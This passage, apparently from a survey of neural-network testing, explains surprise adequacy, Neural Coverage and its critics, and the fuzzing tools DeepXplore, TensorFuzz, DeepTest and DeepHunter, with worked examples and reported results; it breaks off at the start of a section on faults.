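In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) start from the idea that a network is most likely to fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They record each input's activation trace, the list of activations of a chosen set of neurons (usually one layer), and compare it with the traces of the training inputs in one of two ways.

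The likelihood version centres a small bell-shaped curve on every training trace and averages the curves. The result is a density, which is high where training traces are common and low where they are rare. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the density at the new input's trace:

LSA(x) = −log(density at the trace of x)

The distance version works only for classifiers:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class.

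Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training traces are (1, 1) and (2, 1) for cats and (5, 1) for a dog. The network classifies a new picture with the trace (2, 2) as a cat. The new trace is 1 away from the nearest cat trace, which is 3 away from the dog trace, so the picture's surprise is 1/3, or about 0.33. Another picture classified as a cat has the trace (2, 7), which is 6 away from the same cat trace, so its surprise is 6/3, or 2.

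These numbers describe single inputs. To rate a test suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U, divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and count the buckets that the tests reach:

SC(T) = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one test) / n

This measure is called surprise coverage. With U = 2 and four buckets, the two pictures fall in the first and last buckets, so coverage is 50%. With U = 10, both fall in the first bucket and coverage is 25%.

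The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign might be extremely surprising to a network that classifies animals without being a useful test of it. But Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the bound by hand, and for the likelihood version it ranged from 5 for a steering network to 2,000 for a digit classifier.

Networks were less accurate on more surprising test images, and adversarial examples mostly had higher surprise than ordinary images. A standard score for this separation is the chance that a random adversarial example ranks above a random ordinary image, which would be 50% for guessing. Across five attack methods, the distance version scored 97% to 99% on MNIST digits and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

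However, the result depends on the layer. For adversarial digits made with the CW method, the likelihood version scored 99.6% with one layer and 38% with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were usually less surprising than the ordinary ones. The result also depends on randomness in training. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same digit network 100 times, and the likelihood version's score on adversarial images ranged from 88% to 96%.

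Surprise coverage is harder to saturate than neuron coverage, partly because each test can fill only one bucket. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 MNIST test images, likelihood-based surprise coverage rose from 29.5% to 62%, while neuron coverage rose from 42.7% to 45.5%. They did not test the effect of adding 5,000 ordinary images, but it seems unlikely that these would have doubled surprise coverage when the first 10,000 reached only 29.5%. They also used surprise to choose 100 adversarial images for extra training. Choosing images from the full range of surprise, instead of only its lower part, gave the best results in 13 of 23 setups.

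### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, reject the comparison between a neuron and a line of code because a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's output, while a line that does not run has no effect. The activations of neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, so Yuan and colleagues treat the layer as the basic unit.

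Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it should capture: the exact values of the activations, the correlations between neurons, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and how dense that distribution is in different places. The other four are practical requirements that a criterion be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations (which graphics processors do quickly), update with little computation when a new test arrives, and have no settings to tune. Distance-based surprise coverage fails the updating requirement because it compares every test with every training input. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that assessing one test suite this way took more than 12 hours.

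Their own measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses variance and covariance. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a network whose layer l has m_l neurons:

NLC(T) = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

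The inner sums run over all pairs of neurons in the layer, including each neuron paired with itself, which gives its variance.

The four-neuron layer from the previous section shows the calculation. Neuron 1 outputs 0 on input A and 4 on input B, so it is 2 away from its mean each time and its variance is 4. Neuron 3 outputs 3 and 0, so its covariance with neuron 1 is −2 × 1.5 = −3, which counts as 3 because NLC sums absolute values. The sum over all 16 entries of the covariance matrix is 49.7, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of 3.1, which is not a percentage, unlike the earlier scores for this layer.

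Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that adding tests can reduce the variance. They therefore update the value only when it increases and ignore any test that would lower it.

NLC worked well as a guide for fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a fuzzer that kept mutated images if they raised NLC produced 10,000 images, and a ResNet-50 network misclassified 8,716 of them. Random mutation gave 4,730 errors in 10,000 images. With neuron coverage as the guide, the fuzzer kept only 1,817 images, of which 1,063 caused errors. On ImageNet, the errors found with NLC covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random mutation. However, these results are per image kept, not per run of the network, and the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations of an image before keeping one, while random mutation kept the first.

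### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. NLC competes with surprise adequacy, a measure that two of the paper's five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, created with Robert Feldt, who gave feedback on the paper. Much of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

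They require three properties:

- Coverage never falls when a tester adds tests.
- Coverage does not depend on the order of the tests.
- Coverage has a known maximum, so that a tester can tell when to stop.

The critics give an example in which adding tests to a suite lowers its NLC score. It uses one neuron, for which NLC is the variance of the activations. Two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Two more tests produce +5 and −5, which lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

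Counting only increases prevents the drop, but the result then depends on the order:

| Order of activations | After two tests | After four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 5, −5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5, −5, 10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

In the first order, the update rule discards the last two tests because they would lower the variance. In the second order, every test after the first raises the variance, so all four stay in the calculation.

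The rule can even discard a test whose activation is outside the range of all earlier ones. A new activation lowers the variance if its distance from the mean is less than σ√((n + 1)/n), where σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and n is the number of earlier tests. After activations of +10 and −10, that limit is about 12.2, so an activation of +12 would reduce the variance from 100 to 98.7 and the rule would discard the test. With thousands of tests, the limit is almost exactly one standard deviation.

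To measure how much the order of tests affects NLC, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest NLC value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Variation of this size could easily hide the effect of adding a few hundred tests to an existing suite, though it would not affect a comparison between a very good suite and a very poor one, whose NLC values can differ many times over.

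TensorFuzz, a fuzzing tool for neural networks, has the same weakness as NLC. It counts an activation trace as new if the trace is far enough from those already stored. With a required distance of 1.5 and a single neuron, the activations 0, 1, 2 in that order give two new traces (0 and 2), while the order 1, 0, 2 gives only one.

The two sides disagree about aims on the third property. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC because, they argue, nobody can yet eliminate a network's errors. They tell developers to raise it as high as they can, and suggest that when it stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. The critics reply that developers need a clear stopping point, though they accept that an open-ended score can still help guide a fuzzer or compare test suites.

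Surprise coverage has all three properties, but it gets them from its buckets and hand-picked upper bound, the kind of settings Yuan and colleagues wanted to eliminate. The first two properties don't require buckets. For instance, the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest output is continuous, never falls and does not depend on order. But it has no known maximum either, and it doesn't measure how neurons vary together.

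### What the sum of covariances leaves out

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question whether adding up covariances captures the correlations that motivated NLC. They compare two layers of three neurons with these covariance matrices:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |

In the first layer, neuron 2 varies with neurons 1 and 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with either. The entries add up to 16 for each layer, so both have an NLC of 16/9, or about 1.8.

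The critics suggest using the determinant instead, a single number that reflects the volume over which the activations spread. The determinant differs between the two matrices: it is 56 for the first and 48 for the second.

The two measures can also rank tests in opposite orders. If two neurons each have a variance of 4 and vary independently, the entries of their covariance matrix add up to 8 and the determinant is 16. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, the sum is 16 and the determinant is 0. NLC therefore gives twice as high a score to tests that never make the two neurons behave differently, which seems backwards for a measure of how thoroughly tests explore a layer.

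The determinant takes longer to compute, and one neuron whose activation never changes makes it zero, whatever the others do. The critics also concede that using the determinant would not give NLC the three missing properties.

Adding the layers together causes a further problem. Covariances grow with the square of the activations, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much. In the critics' measurements, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total for every network and dataset, so in practice NLC mostly measures the spread of the network's final scores. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately, although one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall ranking.

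### The dispute over ranking test suites

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test suite for a neural network, so Yuan and colleagues tested their measure on three suites whose ranking by coverage they thought was obvious. They took 100 test images and added copies with random noise to make one suite as large as the original test set and another ten times as large. They assumed that the original set should score highest, since it contains thousands of different pictures, followed by the larger noisy set and then the smaller one.

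NLC gave this order for all six image classifiers, while most other criteria ranked the larger noisy set first. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the real test images added 7.5 percentage points of multisection coverage (with 100 sections per neuron) to what the training data had covered, while the same number of noisy copies added 45 points. This is a serious objection to multisection coverage if it is meant to reward variety that a person would recognize.

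The critics answer that noisy copies of an image may look alike to a person but produce quite diverse activations. They compared average histograms of activations on CIFAR-10 and found that noisy copies of 100 random images came very close to the full test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster were almost 200 times further from it. But matching an average does not require much variety, since 100 well-chosen images can have the same average as 10,000. The experiment shows that a small sample can be representative, but not that it is as diverse as the full set.

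In the second disputed ranking, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than the ordinary test set, because it reveals more faults. The critics object that finding faults is different from covering behaviour. In ordinary software, one test that crashes the program usually covers much less code than a full suite that passes.

Yuan and colleagues then applied adversarial changes to 1,000 test images, limiting the changes so that the network's answers stayed the same. Because the changed images cause no new errors, they expected them to score below the full test set, which is ten times larger. Of the criteria they tested, only NLC gave that result for all three networks and both attack methods.

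Kim, Humbatova and colleagues think such images are valuable because they lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer. They checked this with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network altered to stand in for real faults. The perturbed images exposed 46 mutants and the original test set exposed 44. This supports the claim that the images are useful tests, but the difference is only two mutants. The critics also don't mention limiting the perturbed set to 1,000 images, and its smaller size was half the reason for expecting it to score lower.

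For future comparisons, they propose building a series of suites, each containing the previous one plus more tests, so that the correct order is known. They call the fuzzing experiment properly designed. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, a separate group (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) later tested NLC on the language models Llama-2, BERT and T5. They found that adding adversarial texts lowered plain NLC every time. For Llama-2, it fell from 0.180 to as little as 0.162. The version that counts only increases sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which the group attributes to the order of the tests.

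They also repeated the diversity ranking with altered copies of a small set of texts instead of noisy images. Plain NLC produced the expected order in one of five cases, and the increase-only version did so in three. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, which had failed on images, produced it in all five. Plain NLC still scored the original texts well above both sets of copies every time, but in the other four cases it ranked the smaller set of copies above the larger one.

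## How the testing tools search for inputs

A coverage criterion can rate a test suite, but it doesn't produce the tests. AFL produces them by mutating inputs and keeping those that reach new code, and almost every step of that loop has to change before it can test a neural network. Flipping random bits in a photograph mostly produces speckle, so a tool needs a way to keep its inputs realistic as well as a coverage measure. It also needs an oracle that doesn't rely on crashes, because a wrong answer doesn't cause one.

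Four tools from 2017 and 2018 show the main ways to search for inputs. DeepXplore follows gradients to find new inputs, while DeepTest, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter mutate inputs at random, as AFL does.

### DeepXplore: a search for disagreement

Pei and colleagues invented neuron coverage for their tool DeepXplore, which uses differential testing as its oracle. It runs several networks built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the generated inputs.

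The search starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network at random, called j here, and tries to change the input so that j abandons class c while the others keep it. It also tries to activate a neuron, n, that no earlier test has activated. Both aims go into one number, which the search tries to make as large as possible:

objective(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

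Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c on input x, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on changing network j's answer, and a larger λ₂ puts more weight on coverage. DeepXplore then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
2. Alter the gradient so that the changed input will still be realistic.
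3. Multiply the gradient by a step size, s, and add it to the input.
4. Run all the networks. If j now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test, record which neurons it activated, and go to the next seed. Otherwise, pick another uncovered neuron and return to step 1.

DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until the saved tests reach a level of neuron coverage that the tester has chosen in advance.

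Pei and colleagues illustrate the search with a picture of a red car and two networks that tell cars from faces. The numbers below are invented, with λ₁ set to 1, λ₂ set to 0.1, and a neuron counted as covered when its output is above 0.75. DeepXplore has picked network B as the one whose classification it will try to change.

| Image | A's probability for "car" | B's probability for "car" | Activation of the chosen neuron | Objective |
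|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| After step 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| After step 2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| After step 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

After the third step, B gives "face" a probability of 0.55, so the networks disagree and DeepXplore saves the image. The activation values go up and down because the tool picks a new neuron each time. None of the chosen neurons passed 0.75, but DeepXplore saves an image based only on whether the networks disagree.

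DeepXplore differs greatly from AFL, which keeps an input that reaches something new, whether or not it reveals a bug. DeepXplore discards an image if the networks agree on it, even if it activates a hundred new neurons. It also never uses a generated image as a new seed, so it has no growing corpus. Coverage affects the direction in which the image changes and when the whole run stops.

At a threshold of 0, which Pei and colleagues used in their main experiments, the coverage term has a limited effect even on the direction of the step. If the chosen neuron is a ReLU that the current image doesn't activate, its gradient is zero and the term adds nothing, so the term can only strengthen neurons that the image already activates. A higher threshold partly avoids this problem, because a neuron with an output between zero and the threshold is still uncovered but has a usable gradient.

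### Keeping the inputs realistic

A raw gradient changes every pixel by a different amount, which usually looks like faint noise. Pei and colleagues instead wanted changes that a camera might really record, so they wrote three rules for images:

- **Lighting:** all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides which.
- **A single rectangle:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
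- **Dirt:** several tiny patches may become darker, but not brighter.

For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. It may not remove entries or change the code, so the altered app should still work. In one example, a malware detector classed a malicious app as harmless after changes that included adding the permission to make phone calls.

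The lighting rule matters most for judging the results, because Pei and colleagues used only this rule in all their image experiments, apart from a set of illustrations. It reduces a gradient with thousands of entries to a choice between making the image brighter or darker. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a seed has at most 510 brighter or darker versions, and a tester could try them all without computing a gradient.

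### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 randomly chosen seed inputs per run. The table shows how many inputs DeepXplore found that made the networks disagree.

| Data | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073 | 1,968 | 827 |
| Photographs | 1,969 | 1,976 | 1,996 |
| Road images | 1,720 | 1,866 | 1,930 |
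| PDF files | 1,103 | 789 | 1,253 |
| Android apps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Finding one such input took about a second on average on a laptop. With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. It also reached 100% neuron coverage on every network, in under eight seconds for the digit networks and about three minutes for the Android ones. However, for the three kinds of image data, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

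Differential testing can't find a mistake that all the networks share, and it works less well when the networks are nearly identical. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit network with variants of itself, stopping each search after 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When the variant instead had one more filter in each convolutional layer, DeepXplore needed only 70 steps.

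The generated inputs can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 of them to the training set of each digit network, using the networks' majority vote as the label. They report that this improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. In another experiment, they deliberately mislabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones. They generated images that a network trained on the clean data classified as nines and a network trained on the altered data classified as ones. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

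### What the coverage term contributed

These results don't show whether DeepXplore needs neuron coverage, because every run also included the term for disagreement. Pei and colleagues tested this with an ablation, running DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and again with it on (λ₂ = 1). They ran this comparison three times.

| Run | Coverage term | Neuron coverage | "Diversity" | Disagreements found |
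|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 69.4% | 237.9 | 871 |
| 1 | On | 70.6% | 283.3 | 776 |
| 2 | Off | 66.7% | 194.6 | 789 |
| 2 | On | 67.8% | 253.2 | 680 |
| 3 | Off | 68.9% | 170.8 | 734 |
| 3 | On | 70.2% | 182.7 | 658 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point each time but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, so the tool was better at finding failures without it.

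Pei and colleagues argue that the number of failures is the wrong measure. Anyone can turn one image that fools a network into a thousand by changing it slightly, but those failures will probably all have the same underlying cause. The researchers would rather have fewer but more varied failures, and they report that the coverage term increased diversity by between 7% and 30%.

The argument is sound, and AFL has the same problem when it sorts crashes that may come from one bug. But the diversity score adds up the pixel changes between each generated image and its own seed and averages the result, so it does not measure how much the failures differ from each other. Ten identical images would get a high score if they were all far from their seed.

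Only the lighting could be changed, so the score mostly measures how much brighter or darker the images became. If the values of an MNIST image's 784 pixels run from 0 to 1 in this calculation, the average change per pixel in the first run was about 0.30 without the coverage term and 0.36 with it. The coverage term may work against the search for disagreement, so that the image changes more before the networks disagree. The experiment didn't count distinct causes of disagreement, so it doesn't show whether the coverage term helps to find more of them.

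DeepXplore also took longer to find its first disagreement on all five datasets when Pei and colleagues raised λ₂, the weight on neuron coverage, from 0.5 to 3. The search took 11% longer for Android apps and 37% longer for digits, and the time for PDF files rose from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds. They concluded that 0.5 tended to be the best value, but it was also the lowest they tried in that comparison. For the main results, they used 0.1 on four of the datasets. The 2019 magazine version of the paper leaves out the ablation.

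### TensorFuzz: AFL's loop with a distance check

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) kept much more of AFL's design. It mutates inputs at random and adds a mutated input to its corpus if that input produces new coverage, but it defines "new" differently from AFL.

TensorFuzz stores a list of activations for each saved input, and saves a new input only if its list is farther than a chosen limit, L, from the closest stored one. Suppose L is 1.5 and the tool tracks two neurons, with (1, 1) and (4, 5) already stored. An input with the activations (2, 1) is 1 away from (1, 1), so TensorFuzz discards it. An input with the activations (1, 4) is 3 away from (1, 1) and about 3.2 away from (4, 5), so TensorFuzz saves it.

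Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that took little compute and worked on any kind of network, including those without ReLUs or clearly separated layers. They often got good results by tracking only the last layer or the one before it. Comparing a new list of activations with every stored one would become slow as the corpus grows, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search, which can miss the closest match. A miss makes the new input look further from the stored ones than it is, so the tool may keep a few inputs that it should have discarded.

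To choose which input to mutate next, TensorFuzz favours recent ones. At time t, the probability of picking an input that joined the corpus at time t_k is:

p = e^(t_k − t) / (sum of the same expression over the whole corpus)

If one input joined per unit of time, the newest would have a 63% chance of being picked, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 9%. AFL favors recent inputs less strongly, since its favored set includes an input for every edge reached so far. Odena and Goodfellow found that picking inputs at random worked acceptably but more slowly.

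TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, and the tester can limit how far each pixel moves from its value in the original seed. It mutates text by deleting, inserting or replacing one random character. The tester writes the oracle, which can be any check.

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments. The first searched for inputs that trigger a "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result, such as zero times infinity. They trained a network to read digits, deliberately using an unsafe formula for its error score. The network classified 98% of the validation images correctly, and no image in MNIST triggered a NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

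TensorFuzz argues that gradients might not help find NaNs, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to a NaN. A check for the exact value 0xdeadbeef poses the same problem, since a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Someone who suspected a particular logarithm of producing NaNs could use a gradient to push its input towards zero, but would need to know roughly where the bug is.

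In the second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for errors caused by quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. They reduced the numbers in a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16. Both versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For 70% of the seeds it tried, TensorFuzz found a nearby input on which the two versions disagreed, while random search with the same number of mutations found none. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4, which would be visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but Odena and Goodfellow expected nearly all the images to remain readable.

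The third experiment in the TensorFuzz paper tested a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays one text character at a time. The goal was to find opening strings that would make the model produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got it to produce six of them and random search got one. Both methods also made the model repeat words, so coverage guidance gave no advantage there.

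These comparisons test guidance better than DeepXplore's main results do, because they include an unguided search. But they may not isolate the effect of the coverage signal. TensorFuzz can mutate its saved inputs again, so its changes accumulate over many rounds. If the random search started from the original seeds each time, its inputs stayed closer to them. Comparing TensorFuzz with a search that saved inputs at random and kept mutating them would show how much the distance check contributes.

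A later version, *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), is closer to ordinary software testing. The tester states a property that some function should always have, and the tool looks for inputs that violate it. The tool found broken loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training, in popular public code. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and they are easier to judge than a disputed image because there is a clear right answer.

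### DeepTest: weather, camera angles and steering

DeepTest applies neuron coverage to networks that steer a car. It replaces noise with nine changes that a camera on a real road might record: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, slanting, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Since a search through all their combinations would take too long, the tool uses a greedy method, which builds on whatever has just worked:

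1. Take the image most recently added to the stack of images to explore.
2. Pick two transformations at random, each with a random strength. If earlier transformations of this image raised coverage, use one of those as the first of the two.
3. Apply both and run the network.
4. If neuron coverage rises, save the new image, put it on the stack, and remember both transformations. If not, count a failure.
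5. After a set number of failures, go to the next image.

This is close to AFL's loop, but it also keeps track of which mutations worked. *DeepTest* compares the guided search with applying seven of the transformations one at a time, at ten strengths each, to the same 100 road images. It reports that the guided search reached higher coverage than the 7,000 images this produced.

| Network | Original 100 images | 7,000 transformed images | Guided search |
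|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (convolutional part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search needed only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. Much of its advantage may come from combining transformations, though, because each of the 7,000 images it was compared with had only one. A comparison with random combinations would have been fairer.

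DeepTest doesn't need a second network. Its oracle is metamorphic testing, which checks that a change to the input that should not alter the answer does not alter it. A car should steer about the same way in light fog as in clear weather. Since several steering angles can be safe, the tool allows some error:

(human's angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × (the network's mean squared error on ordinary images)

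The human driver's steering angle comes from the recording of the original drive. DeepTest scales angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the sharpest turn the car can make. Rambo's mean squared error was 0.05. With λ at 5, the rule accepts a squared error of up to 0.25, or an error of 0.5 on this scale, which is 12.5 degrees.

At that setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors across the three networks, and the researchers judged 130 of them to be false alarms. The total is very sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 5 to 10 cut the errors in rain from 741 to 63 and those in fog from 4,448 to 2,801.

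Rambo's errors in fog make up 4,112 of the total, or 65%. The coverage-guided search produced only 820, or 13%. The other errors came from applying fog, rain or a single transformation directly, without coverage guidance. The total is therefore mainly evidence that realistic transformations expose errors, and much weaker evidence about neuron coverage.

The researchers checked whether neuron coverage was related to the networks' output by correlating each image's coverage with the steering angle. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations were −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three were statistically significant, and the researchers took them as support for using coverage as a guide, but the relationship is very weak for Chauffeur and Rambo.

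Retraining Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images cut its error on other foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10, and on other rainy images from 0.13 to 0.07. Its error on the original images also fell, from 0.10 to 0.09.

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepRoad, a follow-up tool whose developers argued that DeepTest's filters can't reproduce complex weather. DeepRoad instead turns ordinary road scenes into snowy or rainy ones using a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce convincing images.

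### DeepHunter: stacking changes without losing the meaning

An AFL-style fuzzer applies mutations on top of earlier mutations. After five rotations, an image of a digit may no longer be readable, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of a fault in the network. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a mutation rule designed to prevent this.

Their tool has eight transformations. Four change pixel values (brightness, contrast, blur and noise), and four move pixels around (shifting, scaling, slanting and rotation). An image can go through only one movement in its whole history. Changes to pixel values can accumulate, but only within a budget:

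- if fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, they may have changed by any amount;
- otherwise, every pixel must have changed by less than a share β of the full range.

For example, if α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, up to 99 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image may change by any amount. If 100 or more change, each must change by less than 51 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Comparing a rotated image with the original pixel by pixel would be meaningless, so DeepHunter applies the same rotation to the original and uses the result as the new reference. It also generates more mutations of images that have used less of their budget.

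The rest of DeepHunter's loop resembles AFL's, but it uses batches of images instead of single files because a graphics processor can run many images at once. If a mutated image changes the network's answer, DeepHunter records a failure and sets the image aside. The remaining images form a new batch, which joins the corpus if it raises coverage. DeepHunter prioritizes batches that it has mutated less often. It also groups activation values into buckets, an idea taken from AFL's hit counts, so that tiny differences don't count as new.

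Testers can choose among six coverage criteria: neuron coverage, four DeepGauge criteria, and a count of the neurons that have been among the k least active in their layer. Xie and colleagues ran the fuzzer with each criterion for 24 hours on seven networks. The table shows the total failures for the three small LeNet networks and for the four larger networks.

| Criterion used as guide | Average coverage before and after | Failures, small networks | Failures, larger networks |
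|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% → 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| Multisection | 28.8% → 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Boundary | 0.4% → 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% → 12.3% | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k | 41.4% → 45.6% | 10,300 | 39,200 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% → 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

Neuron coverage was by far the worst guide for the search on the larger networks, but it did well on the small ones. On the small networks, multisection coverage rose the most, yet searches guided by it found the fewest failures, so a big increase in coverage didn't reliably go with many failures.

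On ResNet-20, the fuzzer guided by neuron coverage found no failures. After 24 batches, nothing it tried raised coverage, so it stopped saving images. It could then only apply one new transformation at a time to the images it already had, and one mild transformation was never enough to change the network's answer. With the other criteria, the fuzzer kept saving images and could add more transformations to them.

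This suggests that a criterion helps partly by letting the fuzzer build on earlier mutations. If so, saving mutated images at random might do almost as well, but the 2018 experiments did not include that comparison. Yuan and colleagues later made one, and random mutation found far more errors than mutation guided by neuron coverage, though it also kept many more images.

Xie and colleagues also reused the saved images to test quantized networks. When they reduced a random 1% of ResNet-50's weights to 16 bits, between 6 and 22 images exposed an error, depending on the criterion used to generate them. When they reduced half of the weights to 16 bits, between 11,805 and 58,796 images did.

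Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported in the published version of *DeepHunter* that 98% of the mutated images kept their original meaning. The tool also reached higher coverage than TensorFuzz and DeepTest, and found more defects of more varied kinds. Choosing varied seeds mattered more than choosing recent ones, which counts against TensorFuzz's rule of favoring recent inputs.

### Gradient search and random mutation compared

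In principle, gradients are much more effective than random changes when an input has many dimensions. Of all small steps of a given length that change an image's pixels, a step along the gradient increases a neuron's activation the most. A random step of the same length typically has only about 1/√d of the effect, where d is the number of pixel values, and half the time it lowers the activation. The gradient step is therefore about 28 times as effective for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and about 388 times as effective for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

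A fuzzer, however, makes progress by activating any uncovered neuron, so a random step can easily help when thousands are still uncovered. The advantage also shrinks when the tool can change only a few things. A rotation has one setting, its angle, so trying several angles at random works well enough. DeepTest and DeepHunter mostly search through settings of this kind, and so does DeepXplore under the lighting rule.

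Gradient search also works only when the goal varies smoothly with the input. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are difficult to compute for changes such as snow or rain, and suggest that generative networks could supply them. A gradient search needs access to the network's weights, whereas random mutation needs only the activations that the coverage measure uses. Neither method can show that a network has no errors.

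Later tools combined these elements. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes one that, like DeepXplore, combines neuron coverage and incorrect behaviour in a single objective, but only makes changes to the input that a viewer can't see. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists several more. DeepSmartFuzzer plans sequences of mutations with a tree search, DeepEvolution evolves a population of transformed inputs, and TestRNN adapts the approach to networks that process sequences.

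TensorFuzz is no longer under development. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its public repository was created on 6 September 2018 and last changed on 25 September. The repository was still described as a prototype when its owner archived it in May 2023, making it read-only. Research on the coverage measures has continued, and Ren and colleagues were testing them on language models in 2026.

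The four tools differ in these parts of the loop:

| Tool | Feedback signal | How it changes inputs | Oracle | What keeps inputs realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Activation of an uncovered neuron, combined with the networks' class probabilities | Gradient steps | Disagreement between networks | Rules that restrict the gradient, such as lighting only |
| DeepTest | Neuron coverage | Random pairs of image transformations, with a preference for those that worked before | Steering error compared with the human driver's angle | Transformations that imitate weather and camera movement |
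| TensorFuzz | Distance to the nearest stored activations | Random noise or character edits | Any check the tester writes | Valid pixel values or characters, and an optional limit on the change per pixel |
| DeepHunter | One of six neuron-based criteria | Random image transformations | A change in the network's answer | One movement per image and a budget for pixel changes |

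## What counts as a fault in a neural network

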